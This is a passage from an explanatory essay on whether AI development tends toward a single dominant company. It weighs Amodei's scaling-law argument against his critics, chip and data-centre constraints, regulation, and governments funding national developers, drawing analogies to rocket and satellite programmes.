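A shortage of chips could also hold followers back. Sytsma uses estimates of 15 months to five and a half years for building a data centre and two and a half to six and a half years for a chip factory. Those times are much closer to the length of a rocket programme than to the six or seven months it takes to copy a model. China's developers already have this problem. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* discusses the country's shortage of compute, though it credits talent, open collaboration and competition with bringing the Chinese model Kimi K3 close to the American frontier.

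Fast copying is therefore good evidence against a single leader today, but weaker evidence about a future in which leaders withhold their best models and a company's supply of chips determines how much research it can do.

### Amodei and his critics

In a post on X in August 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called AI "*structurally* a technology that tends to concentrate power". He attributed this to scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers use more resources to train them. He accepted that open-weight models help somewhat, but called them "nowhere near a sufficient solution", because whoever has the most compute and chips can get the most use from them.

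Amodei was replying to the investor Gavin Baker, who had said on a podcast that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. An Anthropic executive called this "complete and utter nonsense". According to Kahn, Amodei said that a tendency towards concentration was very different from a future with only one or a few companies.

Amodei's critics think regulation is a bigger danger than scaling laws. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accused him of wanting rules that only Anthropic could easily follow, and said AI was "too powerful to centralize". The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that only rich companies could afford the independent safety tests Amodei supports.

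Amodei answers that Anthropic's proposals favour smaller competitors. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic also wants stricter tests for frontier models than for weaker ones, and wants any slowdown to apply to the best models rather than those catching up. Such a policy would shorten the leaders' lead if governments carried it out as proposed.

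But followers are exempt only while they are behind. Amodei supports testing open-weight models as they get closer to the frontier, which is also when they begin to threaten Anthropic's business. The cost and length of the tests would mostly determine whether the rules then keep rivals out. A $10 million test would hardly matter to a company spending billions, but a six-month delay could eliminate most of a new model's value.

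In July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter asking the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Google and OpenAI signed it. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that refused to sign. Anthropic said in a statement that it had never called for a ban, and described open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". All sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs an open one.

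Catalini also disagrees with Amodei about chips. High prices encourage companies and governments to build more chip factories and data centres, so a shortage should attract new suppliers over time. This happened with railways, which American investors badly overbuilt. It has happened less with the most advanced chips, where TSMC is still the only company at the frontier despite higher demand. Amodei's argument seems stronger for the next few years, when the supply of advanced chips can't grow quickly, and Catalini's for the longer run.

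### Governments and national developers

Governments keep expensive rockets flying because they don't want another country to decide whether they can launch. American conditions on launching the Symphonie satellites, for example, strengthened Europe's case for building Ariane. Governments now have a similar reason to support AI developers. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The British government then began to study how losing access to American models would affect the country's economy and security, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Kahn.

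Britain says its £1.1 billion AI hardware plan and £500 million fund for national AI will make it less dependent. At about $1.30 to the pound, the fund is worth $650 million, enough for three or four training runs of 10²⁶ operations at the rate estimated in the last section. Britain could therefore probably afford to train a capable model. But this funding would not keep it at the frontier, because the two programmes together come to about a fifth of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

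Most governments could therefore support a follower but not a leader, just as ESA's members can keep Ariane 6 flying without making it as cheap as Falcon 9. A national follower would still be worth more than a national rocket in one respect, because it would get much better every year, while an expensive rocket doesn't get cheaper with time. Even a year or two behind the leading developer, it may be good enough for most government work.

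China is the most likely exception, because it has several strong developers, a large home market and good reasons not to depend on American models. Its main difficulty is chips, a problem the government can address only slowly.

The American government may not need to subsidise a second AI developer to keep it at the frontier. The Pentagon had to subsidise rivals to SpaceX because too few other customers would pay for them, but private investors already invest heavily in several AI developers. Goldstein and Salib doubt that a government-funded developer would add much, since it would have to bid against existing companies for the same engineers and chips. They would support a state laboratory only for a specific goal that companies were unlikely to pursue.

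Governments can also reduce competition. In July 2026, some American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. A ban would protect American developers from their cheapest competitors in the US market, though Chinese models would remain available elsewhere. It would resemble the rules that keep American military satellites off foreign rockets, except that it would also apply to private customers.

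If one developer pulled far ahead, its government would probably intervene. Catalini points out that a government can demand access to a powerful model or even nationalise the company that made it. The US government let SpaceX become its main launch provider and then had trouble getting launches for three military missions. It might act sooner with an AI developer, because a model that did most of the country's research would matter far more than a rocket.
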